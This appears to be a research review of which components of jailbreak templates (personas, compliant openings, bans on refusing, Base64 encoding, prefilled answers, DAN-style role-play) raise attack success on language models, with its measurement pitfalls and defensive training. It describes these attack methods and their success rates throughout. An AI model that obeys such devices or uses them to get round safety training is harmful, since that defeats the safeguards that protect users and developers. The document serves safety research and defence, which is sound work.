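# Which Components of Jailbreak Templates Drive Attack Success

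## What a jailbreak template is made of and how its parts are tested

A jailbreak template is reusable text with a slot for a harmful request, written to make a language model answer what it would otherwise refuse. The templates that circulate online are often long and combine several devices. They may give the model a character to play, set a scene and lay down rules about the form of the answer. When a template works, it is unclear from its success alone which device mattered. This matters to developers because training a model against the wrong part of a template leaves the weakness in place. Researchers have therefore measured how often templates succeed with particular parts present, missing or reworded.

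In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, including harmful material. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to decline requests that break their policies, usually by showing it good responses and rewarding it for responses that human or automated raters prefer. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of causal research on jailbreaks, describes two further methods. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles. In adversarial training, developers expose the model to attacks so that it learns to withstand them. This training mostly changes when a model will use its knowledge, and does much less to remove that knowledge. A template may work because the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse (competing objectives), or because it puts the request in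 a form that safety training did not cover (mismatched generalization).

### The parts of a template

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, split every jailbreak prompt into a question and a template with a placeholder for the question. This split makes controlled tests possible, because an experimenter can hold the questions fixed and vary the template. Feng and colleagues sort the sentences of templates into eight types, but most experiments work with broader groups:

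| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Persona | Gives the model a character or identity, such as a ship's captain |
| Scenario framing | Places the request in a situation, such as a scene in a play or a meeting at a firm |
| Distancing | Presents the request as fictional, hypothetical, historical or someone else's |
| Authority claim | Asserts that the user, or a cited person or body, has the standing to ask |
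| Response instructions | Direct the form of the answer: its opening, its format, or phrases it must avoid |

Researchers choose where to divide a template into components. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) treats the task, the rules and the output directions as one block and attributes the measured effect to the whole block. An experiment on "the persona" tests one particular passage, and a different passage with the same function might give a different result.

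### Three designs

Experimenters compare versions of a template by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers in a way a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

Leave-one-out ablation is the design that needs the fewest runs. The experimenter runs the full template on a set of requests, deletes one component, runs it again and records how far success falls. A template with six components needs only seven versions. *llmSHAP* (2025), which presents a method for explaining model outputs, describes leave-one-out as one of the most direct approaches but limited in scope. It measures how much the template depends on a component when all the others are present, but not what the component does alone. Feng and colleagues warn that deletion may also remove key information or leave the prompt incoherent, so some of the fall in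 success may come from broken prose. They therefore add two gentler changes. One rephrases the component but keeps its meaning, and the other replaces it with a component of another type and adjusts the sentences to fit.

A factorial experiment tests every combination of present and absent components. Chowdhury and colleagues do this with a persona, a scenario and a block of response instructions, which gives eight versions, and they keep the wording and order of the remaining parts fixed. They send each version to the model twice, once with a harmful request and once with a harmless one that matches it in topic and form. The harmless request lets them check whether a version that produces little harmful content has simply left the model unable to answer anything usefully.

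This design shows what each component does alone, what it does in combination with others, and whether the two differ. Its drawback is that the number of versions doubles with every added component. For example, in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two open models for the sum of 3 and 2, preceded by at most one of seven instruction texts and any subset of ten example sums, some of them wrong. That made 8,192 prompts for each model, which was feasible because they needed only the probability of a single output token. Jailbreak studies usually stop at three or four components because they have to collect and judge a full answer to each of 50 or 100 requests per version. The arithmetic results also hint at how much combinations matter. A regression that only added up the effects of the individual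 parts explained 72% of the variation for one model and 77% for the other, leaving about a quarter for interactions and anything else the regression missed.

In observational attribution, the researcher labels the features of existing prompts, records which prompts succeeded and fits a statistical model to the results. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) combines 100 templates with 50 harmful requests on seven models, which yields 35,000 attempts, and labels 37 features. A factorial experiment could not cover that many features, because they have about 137 billion combinations. But nobody varied the features one at a time. People who write an elaborate persona also tend to write long prompts and forbid refusals, and when two features nearly always occur together, researchers cannot tell from the data which one mattered. The figure of 35,000 also overstates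 how much evidence there is about template features, because these vary across only 100 templates, however many requests and models each template is tested with.

### Two invented pairs of components

Suppose an experimenter tests two components, A and B, in all four combinations. The table gives invented success rates for two different cases.

| Components present | Complementary pair | Redundant pair |
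|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 10% | 60% |
| B only | 12% | 58% |
| Both | 70% | 65% |

In the complementary pair, adding A to the bare request raises the success rate by 8 points (from 2% to 10%), while removing A from the full template lowers it by 58 points (from 70% to 12%). Both correctly measure "the effect of A", but a study that reports only one misrepresents the component.

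The interaction puts a number on the discrepancy. If the components simply added up, the pair would reach 2 + 8 + 10 = 20%. It reaches 70%, so the interaction is 50 points:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither = 70 − 10 − 12 + 2 = 50

To isolate an interaction among three components, researchers also need results for each pair. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varies format, persona and urgency in harmless programming prompts, defines its three-way interaction as the actual result minus the baseline and the three separate effects. The remainder therefore includes any interactions between pairs as well as the interaction specific to all three.

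Researchers who want a single figure per component often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors. Lauziere and colleagues describe it in plain terms as the average of what a component adds to all the prompts that could include it. For A in the complementary pair, that is the average of 8 and 58, or 33 points. For B, it is the average of 10 and 60, or 35 points. The shares sum to 68 points, the full increase from 2% to 70%.

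The redundant pair behaves in the opposite way. A alone adds 58 points and B alone adds 56. But removing A from the full template lowers attack success by only 7 points, because B still works without it, and removing B lowers it by only 5. A leave-one-out study of this template would make both components look unimportant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same failure in teams of AI agents. When every agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out fails as a measure of contribution, because the clone does the removed agent's work.

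Shapley shares do not show whether two components are redundant or complementary. The redundant pair has shares of 32.5 for A and 30.5 for B, close to the complementary pair's 33 and 35, although the interaction is −51 in the redundant pair and +50 in the complementary one. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two contributors that are exact duplicates. Each receives a share of one half, which does not show that one of them could be removed. The difference matters to developers because safety training that neutralises A alone cuts the complementary template's success rate from 70% to 12%, but cuts the redundant template's only from 65% to 58%.

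An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Percentages cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and a rise from 2% to 10% is in one sense larger than a rise from 50% to 58%, because it multiplies the successes by five. For yes-or-no outcomes, Lauziere and colleagues use logistic regression, which adds effects in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the additive prediction for the complementary pair is about 43% instead of 20%. The observed 70% is still well above the prediction, but the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 27.

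Interactions are harder to measure precisely than simple effects because they are calculated from four noisy rates instead of two. With 50 requests per version, and treating the results as independent, the standard error of the interaction in the complementary pair is about 9 points. An interaction of 50 points is well above that, but one of 15 could be chance. So could the 8-point gain from A alone, which has a standard error of nearly 5. Medical trials face the same difficulty. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the method's history, describes a trial that sent 1,571 smokers one of eight sets of text messages built from three components. The trial's designers chose that sample size to detect the average effect of each component and treated the interactions as secondary. Jailbreak results are also noisy because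 models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same version can score differently on a second run. *llmSHAP* notes that some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can fail when outputs vary in this way.

### What counts as success

All of these calculations rely on success rates, which depend heavily on the judge. The simplest judge checks each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none. This doesn't measure whether the answer contains useful harmful content, since a model can avoid refusing but ramble, change the subject or be too vague to help anyone. For this reason, Feng and colleagues use four grades: full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

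Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built what has become a common scale for the stricter notion. It comes with 313 forbidden requests in six categories and a judge model that rates each answer on three points: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the judge's other two ratings, each from 1 to 5, are first rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that is not a refusal and has ratings of 3 and 4 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but has no content.

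To check the scale, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 answers. Compared with their labels, keyword matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, nearly half the length of the scale, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks that overcome refusal also tend to make models worse at answering. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model that its makers had trained to have no safety behaviour, and on GPT-4o with harmless multiple-choice questions, so refusal played no role in either test. The methods that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower the scores in both tests.

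A component can therefore make a model more willing to answer but less competent. Keyword matching then records only the gain in willingness, while StrongREJECT may record a loss. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which tested eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword matching, but in only 2.7% when a judge model applied the StrongREJECT instructions. They examined one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. They had not checked the judge model against human labels, but judge error could hardly explain a 93-point gap when most of the answers they read were of this kind.

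Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes have a predictable arithmetic. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example two systems both truly fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It errs in different directions on the two, however, and the reported rates come out at 46% and 60%.

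The same problem arises when comparing versions of a template. Suppose the true success rate is 10% with or without a persona, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes. If the persona's theatrical style makes the judge count 20% of failed answers as successes instead of 2%, the reported rate rises from 11% to 27%, and the persona falsely appears to have an effect. Error rates that stay the same across all versions do less harm, because they shrink a measured interaction but don't create one. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the complementary pair's 50-point interaction would be measured as 40 points.

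It is unclear how inaccurate judges are in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to attacks, and finds them on average only slightly better than chance. The labellers saw only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded easy refusals and made the sample harder, so the result can't be generalised to all answers. The paper also counts 1,437 of the answers as truly harmful, which is 22%, but prints 78% beside that number. Its more useful finding is about Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at a request. In the case the paper plots, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

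Repeated attempts inflate an attack success rate because a request normally counts as a success if any one of its tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, 392 tries raise the chance of at least one success to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had compared the best of 392 answers for its own method with a single answer for a rival, and had reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also sent an older Llama model 160 unaltered requests, with no template, 50 times each at a setting that makes its wording highly random, and got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. A judge's false positives accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, an attack that never succeeds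 will still score 39.5% after 50 tries per request. A test of a template's components is therefore fair only if every version gets the same number of tries.

### How far one configuration represents an attack

After choosing a judge and a number of tries, an experimenter still has to choose a wording and settings, and most studies report results for only one or a few of these configurations. In the position paper *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (May 2026) propose two measures of what this practice leaves out. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and the mean success rate across configurations, divided by the best. It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of them works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

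Maple and colleagues tried both measures on two families of attack, PAIR and bijection learning, using 100 requests and three open models. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites the request over several rounds. They tested each of its three standard strategies (role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority) with one, two and three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the target model a letter code through examples, then sends the request in that code. For this attack, they varied how many letters the code changed and how many examples they gave the model.

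| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

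Union Coverage exceeds the best single configuration by 18 to 33 points. Maple and colleagues conclude that the configurations complement each other, each succeeding on requests that the others miss. But repeated attempts alone might explain the gain. With one round on Mistral-7B, the three PAIR strategies succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests and together covered 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would cover 49%, so the strategies may not specialise in different requests, and running one of them three times might have done about as well. Testing this would require comparing the union with reruns of the best single configuration, which Maple and colleagues do not do. Union Coverage is still the relevant figure for a defender, since an attacker can try more than once.

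The Variant Sensitivity Measure depends on which configurations are included in the mean. In the bijection grids, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded on Qwen3-0.6B or Llama-3.1-8B, and these pull the mean down. On all three models, the best result came from a setting that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not encoded. On Mistral-7B, the six settings without a code have an average success rate of 66%, and the measure falls from 0.80 to 0.19 when calculated over those six alone. Maple and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish every configuration they test and its success rate.

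## Instructions about how to answer, tested on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), one of the earliest controlled studies of response instructions, reports a success rate for every version tested. In the spring of 2023, the researchers put harmful requests in 30 different ways to three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4, its smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. A few of the 30 were popular role-play templates from a website. Most were short instructions that the researchers wrote themselves, and several of these had a control version.

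The main set has 32 requests. Half are the harmful examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, all of which were included, and half come from Anthropic's own adversarial testing, so the companies had already tried to make their models refuse such requests. A second set has 317 requests written by GPT-4, all of which both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had collected all their data. They used it only for the three strongest attacks, so every test of a single component relies on the 32 requests, and each request changes the measured success rate by about 3 percentage points.

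Wei and colleagues read the answers themselves and assigned each answer one of three labels: "good bot" for a refusal, "bad bot" for a harmful answer on the topic of the request, and "unclear" for anything else, such as a garbled or irrelevant reply. The attack success rate is the share of "bad bot" answers. They did not grade quality or accuracy, so a vague harmful answer counts as much as a detailed one. They also tested each attack with a harmless question.

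### Two hypotheses about safety training

The terms "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization" come from Wei and colleagues. Under competing objectives, refusal conflicts with both instruction-following training and pretraining. For example, a prompt may tell the model to open its answer with a sentence of cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. In pretraining data, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most probable continuation is an answer.

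On this account, a model told not to refuse follows the instruction by lowering the probability of the words that usually start a refusal, which makes other openings more likely. Once it has begun an answer, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, it rewarded the answers people preferred but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state. Training therefore involves a trade-off between safety and pretraining, and they argue that making models larger will not remove it.

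Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 learned enough Base64 in pretraining to follow requests written in it, but its safety training probably included no harmful requests in that form. The model might therefore follow a harmful request in Base64 that it would refuse in plain English.

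Developers can close a gap in coverage by adding the missing examples, but they would have to change how they train models to resolve a conflict between objectives.

### Keeping the instruction and changing its content

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by changing what an instruction asked for and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. One control replaced the compliant opening with a neutral greeting. Another reversed the rules against refusing, so that the prompt invited apologies and caveats. For Base64, they encoded only the request or only the answer.

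| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Compliant opening | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting instead | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| Inverted rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 3% | 38% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 answer only | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Such controls separate the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of its presence. Deletion cannot do this, because it also shortens the prompt and removes a possible distraction, and either change might affect the result. The greeting version still dictates how the answer must begin. If any such demand were enough to weaken refusal, the greeting should have worked about as well as the compliant opening. The greeting worked on 2 requests on GPT-4 and 1 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 7 and 9 for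 the compliant opening. One request succeeded on each model with no template, so the greeting added almost nothing. However, besides expressing agreement, the compliant opening was longer than the greeting and had a theatrical, uninhibited tone, which comes close to giving the model a persona.

The inverted rules are a less neutral control, because they encourage the model to refuse. Even so, nearly all of the gap between the two sets of rules must come from the ban helping the attack. The models answered at most 3% of the bare requests, so encouraging refusal could lower that rate very little.

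Instructions may not have to mention refusal to make it less likely. Wei and colleagues also tried a list of rules, in the same format as the explicit ban on refusals, that restricted only the style of the answer. It succeeded on 22% of requests on GPT-4, 25% on Claude and 69% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4 it did about as well as the explicit ban, and on the other two models it did better. They attribute this to the formal style of stock refusals, which the style rules exclude. If they are right, both sets of rules work by making the usual refusal harder to write.

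With 32 requests, some of these differences are better supported than others. If two versions were equally effective, each request on which they disagreed would be equally likely to favour either one. On GPT-4, the compliant opening and the greeting disagreed on at least five requests. The strongest case for a real difference is that they disagreed on exactly five, all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the nine successes against one on GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 2% at most) or for the eight against none for the rules on GPT-4 (under 1%). On Claude, the compliant opening never succeeded, so the greeting control was uninformative.

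The Base64 results fit the second hypothesis less well than Wei and colleagues suggest. They conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but on GPT-4 this rests on a difference of one success (3 with only the request encoded, 2 with only the answer encoded), and on Claude the order reverses (0 against 1). Each encoding has little effect without the other, and their interaction is much clearer than the difference between them, at 11 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 7 requests (22 percentage points) on GPT-4 and 12 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 11 requests (34 points) on Claude.

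GPT-4 and Claude still refused most requests encoded in Base64 when they could answer in plain text (88% and 97%, respectively). They refused less often only when they also had to answer in Base64, and even then GPT-4 refused 66%. Wei and colleagues infer that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses. In one refusal they reproduce, GPT-4 writes out the decoded request in English before declining. Safety training may therefore have fallen short more in teaching the models to write refusals in Base64 than in teaching them to read requests in it.

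GPT-3.5 Turbo's results are better evidence for mismatched generalization. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful, and it failed the harmless question too. It apparently could not read Base64 well enough for the attack to work. The weakness appeared in GPT-4 along with the ability it depends on, as the hypothesis predicts.

Wei and colleagues also combined the compliant opening, the ban on refusing and Base64 in one template, which succeeded on 56% of requests on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude. If the three separate gains had simply added up, the rates would have been 75% and 53%. The components seem to overlap on GPT-4 and reinforce each other on Claude, but the differences are only six and four of the 32 requests, and the researchers did not test the components in pairs. Longer combinations that also restrict style and format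 reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. They had similar success rates on 317 held-out requests, at 93% and 89%, so the attacks were not tailored to the original 32.

### Testing the cause

The ablations are good evidence that the content of a response instruction matters, but they do not show why. Wei and colleagues acknowledge having only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses, because they had no access to the training of the commercial models. The hypotheses were useful for designing attacks that worked, but a different explanation might have suggested the same attacks.

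The hypotheses are also loose enough to fit most results. The competing objectives hypothesis does not predict which objective will win, so it is compatible with the compliant opening succeeding on 22% of requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude. The boundary between the two hypotheses is also unclear, because the paper classifies unusual output formats as mismatched generalization but restrictions on style as competing objectives.

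To test directly whether something in training causes an effect, researchers have to change the training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, did this with a model of about three million parameters, tiny by current standards, and an artificial language of their own. Each input names two operations and a string of symbols to apply them to, and the combination determines whether the input counts as unsafe. The model first learned twelve operations. Safety training then taught it to respond to unsafe inputs with a fixed refusal symbol, but left out two of the twelve. Each omitted operation was identical, except in name, to one that safety training covered.

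When an unsafe input used an omitted operation, the model carried out the instruction with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the method and strength of the safety training. Its accuracy on the same measure was 5% to 73% for ordinary unsafe inputs. These figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense, since the same models also produced the refusal symbol for ordinary unsafe inputs with over 99% accuracy. But the difference is large, at 98.5% against 5% under one training setting. For this small model, Jain and colleagues come close to proving that a gap in safety training is enough to cause the failure.

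Their test of competing objectives, which mixed safe and unsafe material in the same input, is less direct. Accuracy ranged from 27% to 92.5% when they mixed the operations and from 93.5% to 100% when they mixed the symbols. However, they define an unsafe training example as one with two unsafe operations, so an input with one safe and one unsafe operation may have been as unfamiliar to the model as an omitted operation.

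In successful attacks of both kinds, the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, also resembled those for safe inputs, and the weight changes from safety training hardly affected them. One would expect this if the model failed to detect the danger. If its objectives were competing, it should detect the danger but answer anyway.

There is some evidence for such a conflict in larger models. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text, under an attack that exploits the model's tendency to continue text. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised the attack success rate, and a continuation head if switching it off lowered it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut the success rate on one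 set of requests from 16% to 4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64%.

Some of this opposition follows from the definitions. Deng and colleagues also cut off every answer after 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Still, their interventions show that changing the balance between a few identifiable parts can determine whether this model refuses.

Other work suggests that a model can recognise harm without refusing. *HARC* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B represents harmfulness and refusal along different internal directions, especially in its late layers, and proposes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs that a model recognises harm grow stronger as a harmful answer continues. Researchers can detect these signs clearly at special markers inserted into the text, but much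 less well at the words of the answer. These results fit the competing objectives explanation better than the toy model does. But they all come from fully trained models, so they cannot show which stage of training created the conflict.

### Dependence on the first few tokens

Asking for a compliant opening is thought to work in two steps: the model agrees to write the opening, then continues in the same direction. An instruction tests both steps together, so Claude's 0% result might mean only that it declined to write the opening. Later researchers tested the second step separately by writing the start of the answer themselves and letting the model continue, a technique called prefilling.

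In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the beginnings of harmful answers to 330 requests. The model answered almost none when asked directly. Prefilling the first 5 tokens raised the attack success rate to 42%, and prefilling 40 raised it to 57%.

Prefilling can also make a model refuse. The base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with one of several stock refusals, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%. A few words of refusal therefore make a model without safety training look almost as safe as one with it. So safety training can make a model look safe by teaching it how to begin a refusal, while changing little else.

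Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base versions to see whether existing models had taken the shortcut. They measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by the way models learn. In ordinary supervised training, the loss for each token is

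loss = −log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A token predicted at 1% contributes a loss of 4.6, and one predicted at 99% contributes only 0.01. A base model may not expect an answer to begin with a refusal, but once a refusal is under way, it can predict much of the rest. Most of the learning therefore happens at the opening.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where the later tokens are nearly certain. If *p* is greater than 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's prediction, which governs how far training can change that prediction, is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). But when they measured two Llama base models, *p* rose steeply after the first few positions and then settled around 0.5, where the bound barely limits the gradient. The measurements support the general tendency, but the theorem does not show how strong it is in real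 models.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the concentration. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so training adjusts the model more strongly at those positions. This would apply to any text, whether or not the model could already predict how it continued.

The weakness has not disappeared with newer models. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer.

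### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues also tested whether different training would help. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the response began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Afterwards, prefilling succeeded 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training gave less protection against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. Its success rate on the same benchmark fell from 37% to 18%.

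This result makes the two hypotheses harder to separate. Wei and colleagues used the compliant opening to illustrate competing objectives, and they argued that more data would not solve that problem. Yet a few hundred examples removed most of this model's weakness to prefilled openings. Qi and colleagues point out that people do not naturally write text that starts to give harmful help and then refuses, so ordinary training data would hardly ever contain it. At least part of the weakness therefore came from a gap in the training data. It is less certain that the repair extends to other kinds of openings, because the training and the test both used the beginnings of harmful answers.

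Later methods try to extend safety training to more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text, averaged over tokens 20 to 100, rises from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. Lyu and colleagues doubt that extending safety training deeper into the answer will be enough on its own, because harmful text can make a model stop refusing even after a long refusal. They propose training models to recover at any point in an answer.

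*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. This moves the effect of safety training from the opening words of a refusal to the assessment. The reply still depends on that early decision, since overwriting it makes the reply safer or less safe, but the training also makes the reply itself more resistant.

Training on jailbreaks themselves is a more direct way to close gaps in coverage. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that training models to refuse harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak text strongly protected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preference training often reduced attack success by as much or more, but it also reduced helpfulness on harmless requests more.

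FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack it ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not.

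## Role-play templates written by users

Wei and colleagues mostly tested short instructions they had written themselves. ChatGPT users had been sharing longer templates online since late 2022, most of which gave the model a character to play. In the best known, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), the model plays an AI that is free of its developer's rules. During 2023, several research groups collected these templates, sorted them by technique and tested them on the models of the time.

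### What users chose to write

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) classifies 78 templates from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted and voted on them. Three of the researchers sorted the templates independently, then compared results and revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns, which they grouped into three types. Pretending puts the question in a new setting, for example by assigning the model a character. Attention shifting turns the question into another task, such as translating a text or predicting what a program would print. Privilege escalation tells the model to behave as if it had no restrictions.

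Pretending appears in 76 of the 78 templates (97%), privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5. About 78% of all templates use pretending alone. All but one of the privilege escalation templates and all but one of the attention shifting templates also use pretending.

These counts show what users chose to write. Measuring the effect of pretending would also require a good number of templates that don't use it, and this collection has only two.

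Liu and colleagues inserted 40 questions from eight prohibited areas into every template, sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. In four of the areas (fraud, privacy, illegal activities and adult content), GPT-4 answered 6 of 100 questions asked without a template and 71% of those placed in one. In two other areas, political campaigning and government decisions, the models always answered, even without a template. The table below omits those two areas. Its figures appear to be for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and the numbers of templates are calculated from the numbers of attempts.

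| Type | Pattern | Templates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Assigned character | 70 | 83% |
| Pretending | Assumed responsibility | 62 | 84% |
| Pretending | Research experiment | 2 | 90% |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation | 3 | 73% |
| Attention shifting | Logical reasoning | 2 | 62% |
| Attention shifting | Program execution | 2 | 59% |
| Attention shifting | Translation | 1 | 86% |
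| Privilege escalation | Superior model | 10 | 91% |
| Privilege escalation | Simulated jailbreak | 2 | 91% |
| Privilege escalation | Administrator mode | 2 | 80% |

Liu and colleagues name simulated jailbreaks and superior models as the most effective patterns, but only two templates use simulated jailbreaks, too few to separate the pattern's effect from that of the wording. The assigned character, by far the most common pattern, has a middling success rate. Based on the model's overall total, the eight templates without an assigned character succeeded about 81% of the time, nearly as often as the 70 that have one. This comparison is rough because the paper's tables are inconsistent for individual areas and at least six of the eight templates use some other form of pretense. Measuring the persona's effect requires an experiment that adds or removes it, such as the factorial test by Chowdhury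 and colleagues.

Across all eight areas, the templates succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. (The paper's text attributes the 87% rate to GPT-4, but its own counts contradict this.) Version 5.0 of the DAN template succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200, so the DAN persona alone cannot explain a template's success rate.

Some components are so common partly because users copied each other. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 templates posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped those with similar wording. Of the 131 groups, 11 contained nine or more templates, often variants of one original. Success only weakly predicted which templates became popular, though it may have encouraged copying. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, five templates from each of the 11 large groups succeeded on 68.5% of attempts,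 compared with 64.4% for 129 templates from the smaller groups. The model answered 41.0% of the same questions with no template.

A persona could even reduce compliance. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of political lobbying requests sent without a template but 90% of those placed in templates. In one refusal that Shen and colleagues reproduce, the model stayed in character and declined to write campaign emails because that was not the character's purpose.

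### Templates sentence by sentence

Whole-template labels such as "pretending" don't show what else a template contains. To classify the contents more finely, Feng and colleagues split the templates that Liu and colleagues had collected into sentences. They developed the categories with security experts, then two authors and one expert coded the sentences separately and settled their differences by discussion. The eight types cover the background, the character's traits, the actions to perform, the expected output, prohibited output, sample dialogue, reminders of earlier rules, and the slot for the question.

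In templates that assign a character, 39% of the sentences describe the character's traits, usually freedom from ethics or responsibility. Only 6% prohibit particular content in the answer.

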